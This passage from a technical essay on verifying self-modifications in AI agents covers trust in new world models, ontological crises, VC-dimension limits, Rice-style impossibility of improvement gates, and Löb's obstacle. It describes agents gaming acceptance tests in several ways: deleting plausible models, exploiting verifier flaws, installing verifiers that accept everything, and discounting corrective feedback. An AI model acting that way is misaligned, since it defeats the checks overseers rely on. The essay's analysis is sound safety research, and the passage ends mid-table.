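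One half of the proof shows that if the agent lacks total trust in the new model's estimates, there is a decision in which it expects the new model to do worse. Suppose total trust fails for some X and t, so the agent expects X to be worth less than t when the new model's estimate is at least t. If the new model must choose between X and a fixed payment just below t, it will pick X in exactly those cases, and the present agent would rather have the payment. For the converse, Dorst and colleagues start from any decision in which the new model would do worse and construct a quantity and a threshold for which total trust fails.

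For the backwards reader, X can be the payoff from the mountain road. The successor estimates X to be 1 only when the road is blocked and the true payoff is −1.

The condition has to cover trust about every quantity, not just yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues illustrate this with a bet in an example with three possible states, where the agent trusts the new model about every event, and about every event given any other.

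| State | Agent's probability | What the bet pays | New model's expected gain in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −13 | 0.6 |

The new model would accept the bet in all three states, but the agent expects it to lose 0.26.

Approving a world model because it makes better forecasts can lead to worse decisions. Statisticians grade forecasts of events with scoring rules, which measure how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. In the example, a result by Benjamin Levinstein implies that the agent expects the new model to be at least as accurate as itself by every standard scoring rule, yet the agent would still lose by letting the new model take the bet. Dorst and colleagues restore the link between accuracy and good decisions by grading estimates of quantities, such as payoffs, as well as probabilities of events.

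An agent that adopts a model it doesn't value can also lose money for certain. In the camera example, a bookmaker who knows about the planned change could guarantee such a loss as follows.

1. Before the change, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the mountain road is clear. The price is 0.1. The agent thinks that the ticket is worth 0.6 and buys it.
2. After the change, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1 if the road is blocked and costs 1 if it is clear.
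3. If the road is clear, the successor believes it is blocked, takes the bet and loses 1, which cancels the ticket's payout.
4. If the road is blocked, the successor believes it is clear and declines the bet. The ticket pays nothing.

The agent ends up 0.1 worse off either way, although the bookmaker never needed to know the state of the road.

Dorst and colleagues also allow deference to be local. A person may rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, a delivery agent could let a new simulator decide how fast to drive but not which customers to accept. Local deference requires less trust, but someone has to keep the simulator's influence within those limits.

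### What past returns leave open

A do-no-worse guarantee for a belief change therefore amounts to a condition of trust. A test on past returns can't show that this condition holds, because trust also covers decisions that haven't come up yet.

Suppose the new simulator matches the old one except that it reads the ice sensor backwards. The company compares the two on a log of 10,000 summer deliveries, none of which involved ice, so both simulators lead to the same speeds and returns. A larger summer log would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't reveal the fault. In the first frost, the new simulator would send the van up the mountain whenever the road was icy.

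The company can still freeze a policy chosen with the new simulator and test it on held-back data, but the certificate covers only that policy. If the company keeps using the simulator to choose policies after the test, it needs either a test of each new policy or a reason to trust the simulator.

Total trust also depends on the agent's current beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the camera is wired correctly, but the agent is 90% sure the wiring is reversed. It values a successor that reads the camera normally at 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.3, so it refuses a change that would raise its return from 0.2 to 0.6.

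An agent with the wrong utility function refuses correction in a similar way, but a mistaken belief is easier to fix. An agent with a mistaken belief about the road can drive up the mountain once and compare the road with the picture. By Good's theorem, it expects to lose nothing by looking if looking is free. No comparable observation would show an agent with E2 that it should have E1.

Some idealised reasoners, called logical inductors, provably trust their own later beliefs in a related sense. An ordinary agent that retrains its world model has no such proof, so its trust in the new model has to rest on evidence about how that model behaves.

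### Deleting a plausible model

The robust baseline regret method accepts a candidate only if it beats the baseline in every environment that the agent considers plausible. An agent can make this test easier by considering fewer environments. Suppose it has two models of the coming season, and a candidate's advantage over the baseline is −0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The candidate fails the test, but it would pass if the agent dropped the first model.

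| Models that the agent keeps | Worst-case advantage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.2 | Reject |
| Only the second | 0.1 | Accept |

Deleting the first model turns a rejection into a certified improvement of 0.1. If the first model was the correct one, the agent has certified a candidate that does 0.2 worse than the baseline. The calculation is correct, since the candidate beats the baseline in every remaining environment.

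Deletion can never make the test harder, because the minimum over a subset is at least as large as the minimum over the full set. An agent searching for changes that increase its number of certified improvements will therefore tend to find deletions, unless something penalises them. This can happen without any test on the log failing, and the baseline policy stays the same until the agent adopts the candidate.

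An agent should sometimes drop a model, such as when the evidence has made it very improbable. At δ = 0.05, it can ignore models whose combined probability is at most 0.05. If the first model has a probability of 0.3, deleting it leaves a 30% chance that the certificate is false. The candidate's expected advantage would still be 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.01, so an agent that maximizes expected value might accept it. But an average gain of 0.01 is a much weaker claim than a gain of at least 0.1 with 95% confidence.

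The conditions of trust distinguish deletion from learning. Before an agent looks at new evidence, the average of the probabilities it might later give the first model must equal its present probability, 0.3. Deletion sets the later probability to 0 whatever the weather turns out to be. The present agent knows this, so finding out that its successor gives the first model a probability of 0 leaves its own probability at 0.3, and reflection fails. Total trust fails too. Offered a choice between the candidate's advantage and a certain 0.05, the successor would take the candidate, which it values at 0.1, but the present agent would take the 0.05 because it values the candidate at only 0.01.

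Deletion is also hard for the agent to undo. Conditionalisation multiplies a model's probability by a factor that reflects how well the model predicted the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the agent had instead kept the first model at a probability of 0.001, three days of damage reports, each ten times as likely under the first model as under the second, would raise that probability to about 0.5.

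In their position paper on agentic safety, Wang and colleagues argue that a similar loss can occur in learned representations. An agent that optimises a narrow measure may discard distinctions that seem redundant for its reward but are needed to represent harm or consent. The agent then treats corrections involving those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions, and more feedback may not help. It may have learned that certain feedback lowers its reward and given that feedback less weight, without being hostile to correction. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and suggest reserving some capacity for future correction so that ordinary optimisation can't use it up.

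### When the utility function no longer applies

In the cases so far, E1 could score every policy under the new model, even if the score was wrong. A more drastic change to the model can leave E1 unable to score policies at all. Suppose a new simulator predicts traffic and costs more accurately but represents freight as tonnes per hour, with no individual parcels. E1 would then have no deliveries or damaged parcels to count.

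de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology, in his sense, is the model in which it describes its environment, including the states and objects that the model recognises. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The agent has to translate its utility function before it can plan.

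Defining utility over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids the problem because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and gives each new state s the old utility of φ(s). The map can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. To choose φ, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction and tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, one can translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The method adjusts both maps until such round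 trips, starting from either model, match that model's own predictions as closely as possible, for the agent's observations as well as its actions.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was as follows:

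| Position in the new model | Corresponding position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as it should be. The map translates other goals less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new position 4 and 0.496 to position 3, so a second position would be worth about half as much as the best one, although only one position satisfied the original goal.

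A do-no-worse guarantee that spans a change of world model holds only relative to the map between the old and new models. The method doesn't guarantee a unique map, since the search found several local optima and de Blanc reported the best. It also uses only the structure of the models, not what the designers care about. If the old model contained two rooms with the same exits and the same view, swapping them would leave the quality of the match unchanged, so the method couldn't determine which room the goal referred to.

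De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He suggests that programmers could keep the evaluator fixed in practice by specifying a family of models in advance and translating the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and moving between models in the family wouldn't change it, but this works only for models that someone has foreseen.

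### Models that grow without limit

An agent that never deletes a model can have the opposite problem. If it can always move to a more flexible class of models, it may eventually be able to fit any log, and a good fit then no longer indicates that its predictions will be accurate on new data.

Learning theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "a parcel breaks if it weighs at least k kilograms" have a VC dimension of 1, because some choice of k labels any single parcel as breaking and another labels it as safe, but no k labels the lighter of two parcels as breaking and the heavier one as safe.

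*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studies when self-modification preserves the ability to learn. It considers a distribution-free guarantee, meaning that the same amount of data is enough whatever process generates the examples. According to a theorem in the revised version, the guarantee survives if and only if the union of all the classes of rules that the agent could reach through accepted changes has a finite VC dimension.

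If the VC dimension is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n examples, the measured error of every rule in the set differs from its true error by at most a constant times √((K + log(1/δ))/n). Without such a limit, the agent can reach classes with arbitrarily large VC dimension. The amount of data a learner needs in the worst case grows in proportion to that dimension, so no fixed amount is enough for all of these classes.

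Combining the classes in the theorem is important because a class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but the union of all one-rule classes contains every possible rule. An agent that switched to the single rule that best fitted its log would appear to use a very simple model, although it had in effect searched through every rule. The first version of the paper stated its limit for each class separately and handled this problem with an extra assumption about the acceptance test. The revised version builds the union into the theorem.

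Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can lose the guarantee through changes that all count as improvements. They assume that the agent can always find an edit that raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without fitting the data worse, and that its utility function rewards both better fit and more capacity. Every such edit then provably raises utility, so the agent keeps accepting them and the VC dimension grows without limit, even though the utility function never changes. The result depends on the reward for capacity, which many agents wouldn't have. Without that reward, an agent could still lose the guarantee if nothing caps its capacity, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

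The proposed remedy accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new class must lie within a family of rules, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. The error on separate validation data must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every rule in the family, and τ is the required true improvement. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least 0.05. The old rule's true error could be 0.02 lower than measured and the new rule's 0.02 higher, which leaves a true improvement of at least 0.01.

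Because the limit ε covers every rule in the family at once, the chance of error doesn't grow with the number of edits. The agent can safely reuse the same validation data, provided it chose the family and the thresholds before seeing that data. This avoids the shrinking error budget of the Statistical Gödel Machine, but every edit must exceed a margin large enough for the whole family. The required improvement τ also limits the number of edits, as the guaranteed gain per change did for Cai and colleagues.

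The first version of the paper includes experiments that compare this rule with "destructive" agents that keep modifying themselves. When the agents could change their class of rules, the two-gate agent accepted a few early edits and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. A destructive agent kept adding capacity and ended at 0.409. Wang and colleagues call this a 17% relative improvement, which is relative to the lower loss; relative to the higher loss, it is 14%. In another experiment, the class stayed fixed and the agents could change only how they trained. The agent with a cap on the total size of its training steps kept a small gap between its training and test losses, while the uncapped agent had a larger, persistent gap.

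These experiments illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how often ordinary agents would behave like the destructive ones. The revised version omits the experiments. Large neural networks often generalise well even when their VC dimension is far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean that an agent will predict badly. Wang and colleagues reply that hundreds of successive expansions may accumulate risks that a single large network doesn't face. Their comparison of final losses gives limited support for that claim.

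An agent can also lose the ability to learn by reducing its memory too much. In the parcel example, suppose the breaking weight k can be any whole number and the agent moves to hardware with only N possible memory states. It can then store at most N different values of k, however much data it sees. Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent can't learn these rules with a distribution-free guarantee. The rules still have a VC dimension of 1, so a cap on capacity wouldn't block the move.

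## Why no automatic test can recognise every improvement

The tests in the previous sections can fail because the agent has too little data or a faulty model of the world. An agent that rewrites its own program also faces an obstacle that no amount of data can remove. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test can accept every rewrite that improves the agent and reject every rewrite that doesn't, even if the utility function never changes.

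### Policies and programs

A computer can calculate a policy's return exactly if the environment is small and fully known. Moser and colleagues give a set of sufficient conditions: the agent has finitely many actions and observations, the task ends after H steps, the agent has a fixed amount of computing time at each step and takes a default action if it runs over, and all the transition probabilities and rewards are known fractions.

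Under these conditions there are at most |O|^H possible histories, where |O| is the number of possible observations. A delivery agent that receives one of four road reports at each of five stops has at most 4⁵ = 1,024 histories. The computer multiplies each history's probability by its reward and adds the results. It can then do the same for a second policy and compare the totals.

If the computer can only approximate the returns, the comparison may never finish. Two returns that agree to a million decimal places might be equal or might differ further on. The computer can accept a candidate once the approximations show a lead of some fixed size, but it will miss smaller improvements.

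A self-modification replaces one program with another, and a program doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. It may run forever, and if it hasn't stopped after a day, we can't tell from that whether it would stop later. It may also run the verifier that is checking it.

Moser and colleagues identify each program with a number, since any file is a string of bits. J(p) is the true score of program p, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops with an answer: V(p, q) = 1 to accept q, or 0 to reject it. The gate can have two desirable properties:

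- It is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), for all p and q.
- It is complete if J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1, for all p and q.

It is easy to get one without the other. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that runs the gate

Theorem 1 shows that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) = 1 if program p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let J(p) = 0 otherwise. Let the current program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q works as follows:

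1. Compute V(p, q).
2. If the answer is 1, output 0.
3. If the answer is 0, output 1.

| Gate's decision on q | Output of q | J(q) | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, V(p, q) = 1 | 0 | 0 | Soundness, because q is no improvement |
| Reject, V(p, q) = 0 | 1 | 1 | Completeness, because q is an improvement |

The candidate q has to run the gate V on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, shows that this is possible. For any computable way f of turning one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns any program e into one that computes V(p, e) and does the opposite. The program the theorem supplies is q, so q computes V(p, q) and does the opposite. It always stops because V always stops.

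The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and takes at least two comparable values. Suppose the delivery agent runs P0, which scores 0.50 under E1. A candidate could run the gate on itself, then follow P2, which scores 0.35, if the gate accepts it, or P1, which scores 0.58, if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is worse than P0 or rejects one that is better. Requiring the gate only to keep out candidates worse than P0 wouldn't help, since this candidate is worse if accepted.

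### The link to Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a similar result in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. For example, no algorithm can check for every program whether it ever outputs 1, although an algorithm can check whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines, because that is a property of its code.

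For a fixed program p, "q scores higher than p" is a property of q's behaviour. Theorem 1 is therefore nearly a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. They claim no new proof techniques, but they add an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate, and results about search and bounded tests. An earlier paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), similarly describes an adversarial model that would defeat any program meant to decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

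Forbidding candidates to run or imitate the gate would block the construction above, but it wouldn't make improvement decidable. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives Rice's theorem without self-reference. It starts from the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a whole-number solution.

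Suppose a candidate program makes no reference to the gate. It tries whole numbers in an equation one after another and outputs 1 if it finds a solution. This candidate beats a program that always outputs 0 if and only if the equation has a solution. A gate that accepted every improvement and nothing else could therefore be used to determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

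### Searching for one improvement

An agent might only need to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every candidate correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a search that does this, because the search could skip all the hard cases.

Theorem 2 rules out a searcher S that always stops and either returns an improvement from the list or correctly reports that the list contains none. This holds even if S may read the program that generates the list.

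S fails on the following list. The first entry is a candidate q, and every later entry is a copy of the current program p, which outputs 0. The candidate runs S on this list, then outputs 0 if S picks q and 1 otherwise. If S picks q, q outputs 0 just as p does, so S has returned a program that is no improvement. If S doesn't pick q, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so S has missed it. The recursion theorem again allows the self-reference, this time in the program that generates the list.

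### Randomness, secrecy and memory

Real gates are often less predictable than V. A reward model may use random numbers, for example. Theorem 1 still rules out a random gate that stops on every sequence of coin tosses, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses for a given pair of programs (256 sequences for eight tosses) and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. Accepting whenever that probability is at least 1/2 would give a sound and complete gate without randomness, which contradicts Theorem 1.

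Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to write the bad candidate, but that candidate still exists. Secrecy also tends to wear off, because a proposer that sees which of its changes pass can learn to predict the gate. A gate that remembers past decisions doesn't escape either. Whatever is in its memory at a given moment, it then acts as an ordinary gate, and some candidate defeats it. (A gate that consults a person isn't an automatic procedure, so the theorems don't apply to it.)

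A better proposer doesn't enable the gate to recognise every improvement either. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers a statistical model that suggests answers to a problem, paired with a checker that tests them. If no algorithm can decide which problems have an answer, any such pair that always stops will wrongly give up on infinitely many problems that have one. A better model finds more answers within the same budget, but it still misses infinitely many.

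### Tests with a time limit

Practical tests avoid these results by setting limits. Let J_T(p) = 1 if program p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A computer can always calculate J_T(p) by running p for up to T steps. Theorem 3 uses this score and also limits the searcher to B proposals, with at most T_E steps to generate each one. The searcher runs each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first with a higher J_T than the current program.

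This searcher always stops, and anything it returns has a higher J_T. It finds an improvement in J_T whenever one of the B proposals is an improvement, provided each proposal takes at most T_E steps to generate. The limits don't have to be constant, but the searcher must be able to calculate them before it starts.

The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the searcher and finish within T steps. The searcher runs candidates for up to T steps, so it takes more than T steps in total. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

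The guarantee covers only the bounded score. If a program gives the right answer at step T + 1, J_T is 0, just as if it had given no answer.

### A rising score and a falling true score

The gap between the two scores can grow over a series of updates. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which every accepted change raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose an agent has six tasks, numbered 0 to 5. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right within T steps. The four programs p₀ to p₃ behave as follows:

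| Program | Right within T steps | Right, but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and makes another wrong. The gate detects only the gain, so it accepts all three updates. The agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start.

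The proof involves no attempt to fool the gate, and the evaluator and tasks stay the same. Its programs are designed to waste time, but a real agent could make the same trade by cutting its reasoning short, so that it answers easy questions in time but gets hard ones wrong.

The guarantee for a chain of updates still holds for the measured score, which rises from 0 to 3. But the measured score starts 6 below the true score and ends equal to it, so the true score falls from 6 to 3. The change is 3 − 6 = −3, calculated the same way as for two utility functions.

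A longer time limit would reveal the loss, because p₀ would then score 6 and p₃ only 3. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine updates and occasionally retesting with a longer one. This can't fully solve the problem, because the same construction works for any fixed limit if the slow answers are made even slower. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

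### How often a gate would fail

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results. They show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not that an agent would ever propose that candidate.

A designer who finds a program on which a test fails can add the right answer for that program to the test. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) applies this process to testers that check whether a program halts and may answer "I don't know". Each patched tester fails on some other program, which the earlier testers also failed on. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, although no single program makes every tester fail.

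These hard cases might still be rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast algorithm can decide halting for almost all programs in one common model of a computer. The model is a Turing machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape with a left end but no right end. The share of programs the algorithm can decide approaches 100% as the number of internal states grows.

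The result holds because a randomly chosen program moves left and right much like a random walk, so it almost always runs off the left end of the tape before it does anything complicated. The proof doesn't work for a tape without ends, and Hamkins and Miasnikov say they find this dependence on the model of computation unsatisfactory.

Valmari shows that the share of hard programs doesn't shrink to zero in some other programming languages, such as those where every program has enough equivalents among the programs of each larger size. He couldn't determine whether C++ meets this condition.

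We can infer little about self-improving agents from either result, because both count all programs of a given size equally. An agent that makes small edits to ordinary code may never propose a hard case, but one that searches for changes that pass the gate may propose them often, since a change can pass because of a flaw in the gate.

### Gates that demand a proof

A designer can give up completeness and keep soundness. Such a gate accepts a change only if a fixed, sound proof checker verifies an accompanying proof that J(q) > J(p). The Gödel machine works much like this. Schmidhuber acknowledges in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that it must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. In practice, it must also ignore those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

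For the score in Theorem 1, a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. The argument compares two lists:

1. A computer can list every pair (p, q) that the gate would ever accept, by going through all possible proofs.
2. No computer can list every true improvement. Let q be a program that outputs 1. Then q improves on p exactly when p never outputs 1. If p does output 1, running it will eventually reveal this. If a list also revealed every p that doesn't, the two together would decide the question for all programs, which is impossible.
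3. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would produce the second. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many.

Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this limit, and argues that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But people often adopt changes on good evidence without a proof, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. This lets them find more improvements, though they occasionally make mistakes.

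In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tries to measure this trade-off for a statistical gate that classifies each change as safe or unsafe. The gate uses measured features whose values overlap between the two groups. If those values follow two bell curves with means one standard deviation apart, a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe changes can accept at most 26% of safe ones. A gate that wrongly accepts only one unsafe change in a million can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million.

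The alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. One version accepts new parameters within a distance m/L of a safe setting, where m is the safety margin and L is an upper bound on how fast behaviour changes with the parameters. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, this gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, assuming the estimate of L was correct.

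The comparison favours the proof-based gate partly because of how Scrivens sets up the problem. He counts accepted safe changes, whether or not they improve the system. In the main theorems, the statistical gate also can't gather more evidence for later changes, which would help it separate safe changes from unsafe ones. Still, the example shows that a sound gate doesn't have to reject everything.

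### Replacing the verifier

Suppose the delivery agent proposes a new verifier V′ because it runs faster. V′ is sound if

V′(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), for all p and q

No number of correct decisions can establish this claim, though one wrong acceptance would refute it. This remains true if the company replaces J with the bounded score J_T, because it can calculate J_T for any pair but there are infinitely many pairs. Kang and Kim likewise point out that a proof can settle whether a program passes a check in every case, but a finite list of tests can't.

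Suppose the company tries V′ on 10,000 past proposals that were not improvements, and V′ rejects them all. If future bad proposals come from the same source, the company can be 95% confident that V′ will accept at most about 0.03% of them. V′ could still accept about 30 of every 100,000 bad proposals, and one of those could install a verifier that accepts everything.

Future proposals may also come from a different source than the sample did. V′ might accept any proposal longer than the longest one in the sample. Testing V′ on the sample would not reveal this flaw, but an agent that looks for changes V′ will accept has a reason to find it.

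No automatic procedure can check soundness for every possible verifier either. Rice's theorem applies because soundness depends only on what a verifier does, and some verifiers are sound (such as one that rejects everything) while others are not (such as one that accepts everything). Kang and Kim's result about proposers also applies if the score is J_T. Any search for wrong acceptances that always stops will miss them in infinitely many unsound verifiers.

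Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to later changes. No algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is too strong as a claim about individual systems, because an agent that alternates between two programs, both proved safe, keeps changing its behaviour and remains provably safe.

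In the same way, someone may be able to prove that a particular verifier is sound. For example, one can prove in a few lines that everything the searcher in Theorem 3 returns has a higher J_T, whatever programs it receives. An agent could accept V′ based on such a proof if it trusts the system that checked the proof, although Löb's theorem limits what that system can prove about itself.

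## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor's proofs

Suppose the delivery agent acts only on proofs and could build a successor that follows the same rule on faster hardware. Its designers trust the proofs, so they would approve the successor without much thought. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from reaching the same conclusion by the same argument.

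### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A program can check a proof mechanically, line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal theory with axioms about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

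A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but not sound.

Proofs are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, so the language of a theory T about numbers can also express statements about T's own proofs. In that language, □φ denotes the statement that T proves φ. If φ is "P1 earns at least as much as P0 under E1", then φ is about parcels, while □φ is about the existence of a string of symbols that proves φ.

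The reflection principle □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T's proofs accepts this principle for every φ, but that does not imply that T can prove it.

### What Löb proved

Löb's theorem answers that question for PA and for any stronger theory whose axioms a computer can list:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

If T already proves φ, it trivially proves the reflection principle for φ, which is that if φ is provable in T, then φ is true. T can't prove this principle for any other φ.

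The proof of Löb's theorem adapts an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its "if" part holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable" and Santa Claus with φ. A standard construction gives a sentence L for which T proves

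L ↔ (□L → φ)

The proof also uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A and get a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of the following lines, which *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* sets out in nearly the same form:

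1. L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is what L says.
8. □L, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The assumption enters only at line 6. Without it, the argument stops at □L → □φ, which is harmless.

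Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T proves no contradiction. So if T proves its own consistency, T also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

An agent that has a proof of φ can check its lines and conclude φ, but Löb's theorem means that it can't, in general, conclude φ merely from the fact that a proof exists or that a successor will find one.

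### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to agents that build other agents. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent fails because of what the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

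Call the present agent A1 and the proposed successor A0. Both follow the rule "take an action b only if T proves Safe(b)". For the delivery agent, Safe(b) could mean that taking action b leaves the expected return under E1 no lower than P0's. Assume that doing nothing is harmless. A1 then reasons as follows:

1. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof in T that it is safe.
2. It is safe if A0 will take only safe actions. A1 therefore wants T to prove: for every b, if A0 takes action b, then Safe(b).
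3. By reading A0's code, A1 can prove in T: for every b, if A0 takes action b, then □Safe(b).
4. To get from step 3 to the goal in step 2, A1 needs T to prove: for every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T also proves Safe(b) for every b.

So T would have to prove that every action is safe, including driving the van into a river. If T is sound and some actions are unsafe, the statement in step 4 has no proof. A1 therefore can't approve A0 this way, even though A0 has the same goal and the same rule and would take only safe actions.

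The problem arises even if A0 has no flaw, and it remains even though A1 already acts on T's proofs. A1's code makes it act on any proof it finds, but this doesn't imply that T proves those proofs to be reliable.

### Successors that are too clever to predict

A1 could avoid step 4 by working out exactly what A0 will do in every situation and proving each action safe. This may be feasible if A0 faces only 1,024 possible histories, as in the example with five stops and four road reports. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents avoids the problem similarly by assuming that the agent knows what each modification will do.

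This works only while A0 is no better than A1 at finding good actions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about what they call Vingean reflection (after the novelist Vernor Vinge), which is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. If the agent could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are, so it has to reason about them abstractly. Similarly, a chess programmer can't predict the moves of a program that plays better than she does, but she can still have good reasons to expect it to win.

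A1 may prove that the motors start only after the checker has accepted a proof, but it may not simulate A0 to see which proof that will be. Steps 2 to 4 of the derivation are therefore stated for every b. A1 needs the reflection principle because it has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation doesn't respect this limit. They study agents that use formal proofs because they consider proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, but they think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The obstacle is therefore a result about a simplified model, and it is unclear how much of it applies to agents that rely on statistical evidence.

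### Who vouches for the verifier

The closest match to safe policy improvement is a design by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback policy and a "suggester", a clever component that nobody fully trusts. After each observation o, the suggester may propose an action a together with a proof in T that

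EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

where EU is expected utility. If the proof checks out, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the fallback action.

| | Safe policy improvement | Fallenstein and Soares's agent |
|---|---|---|
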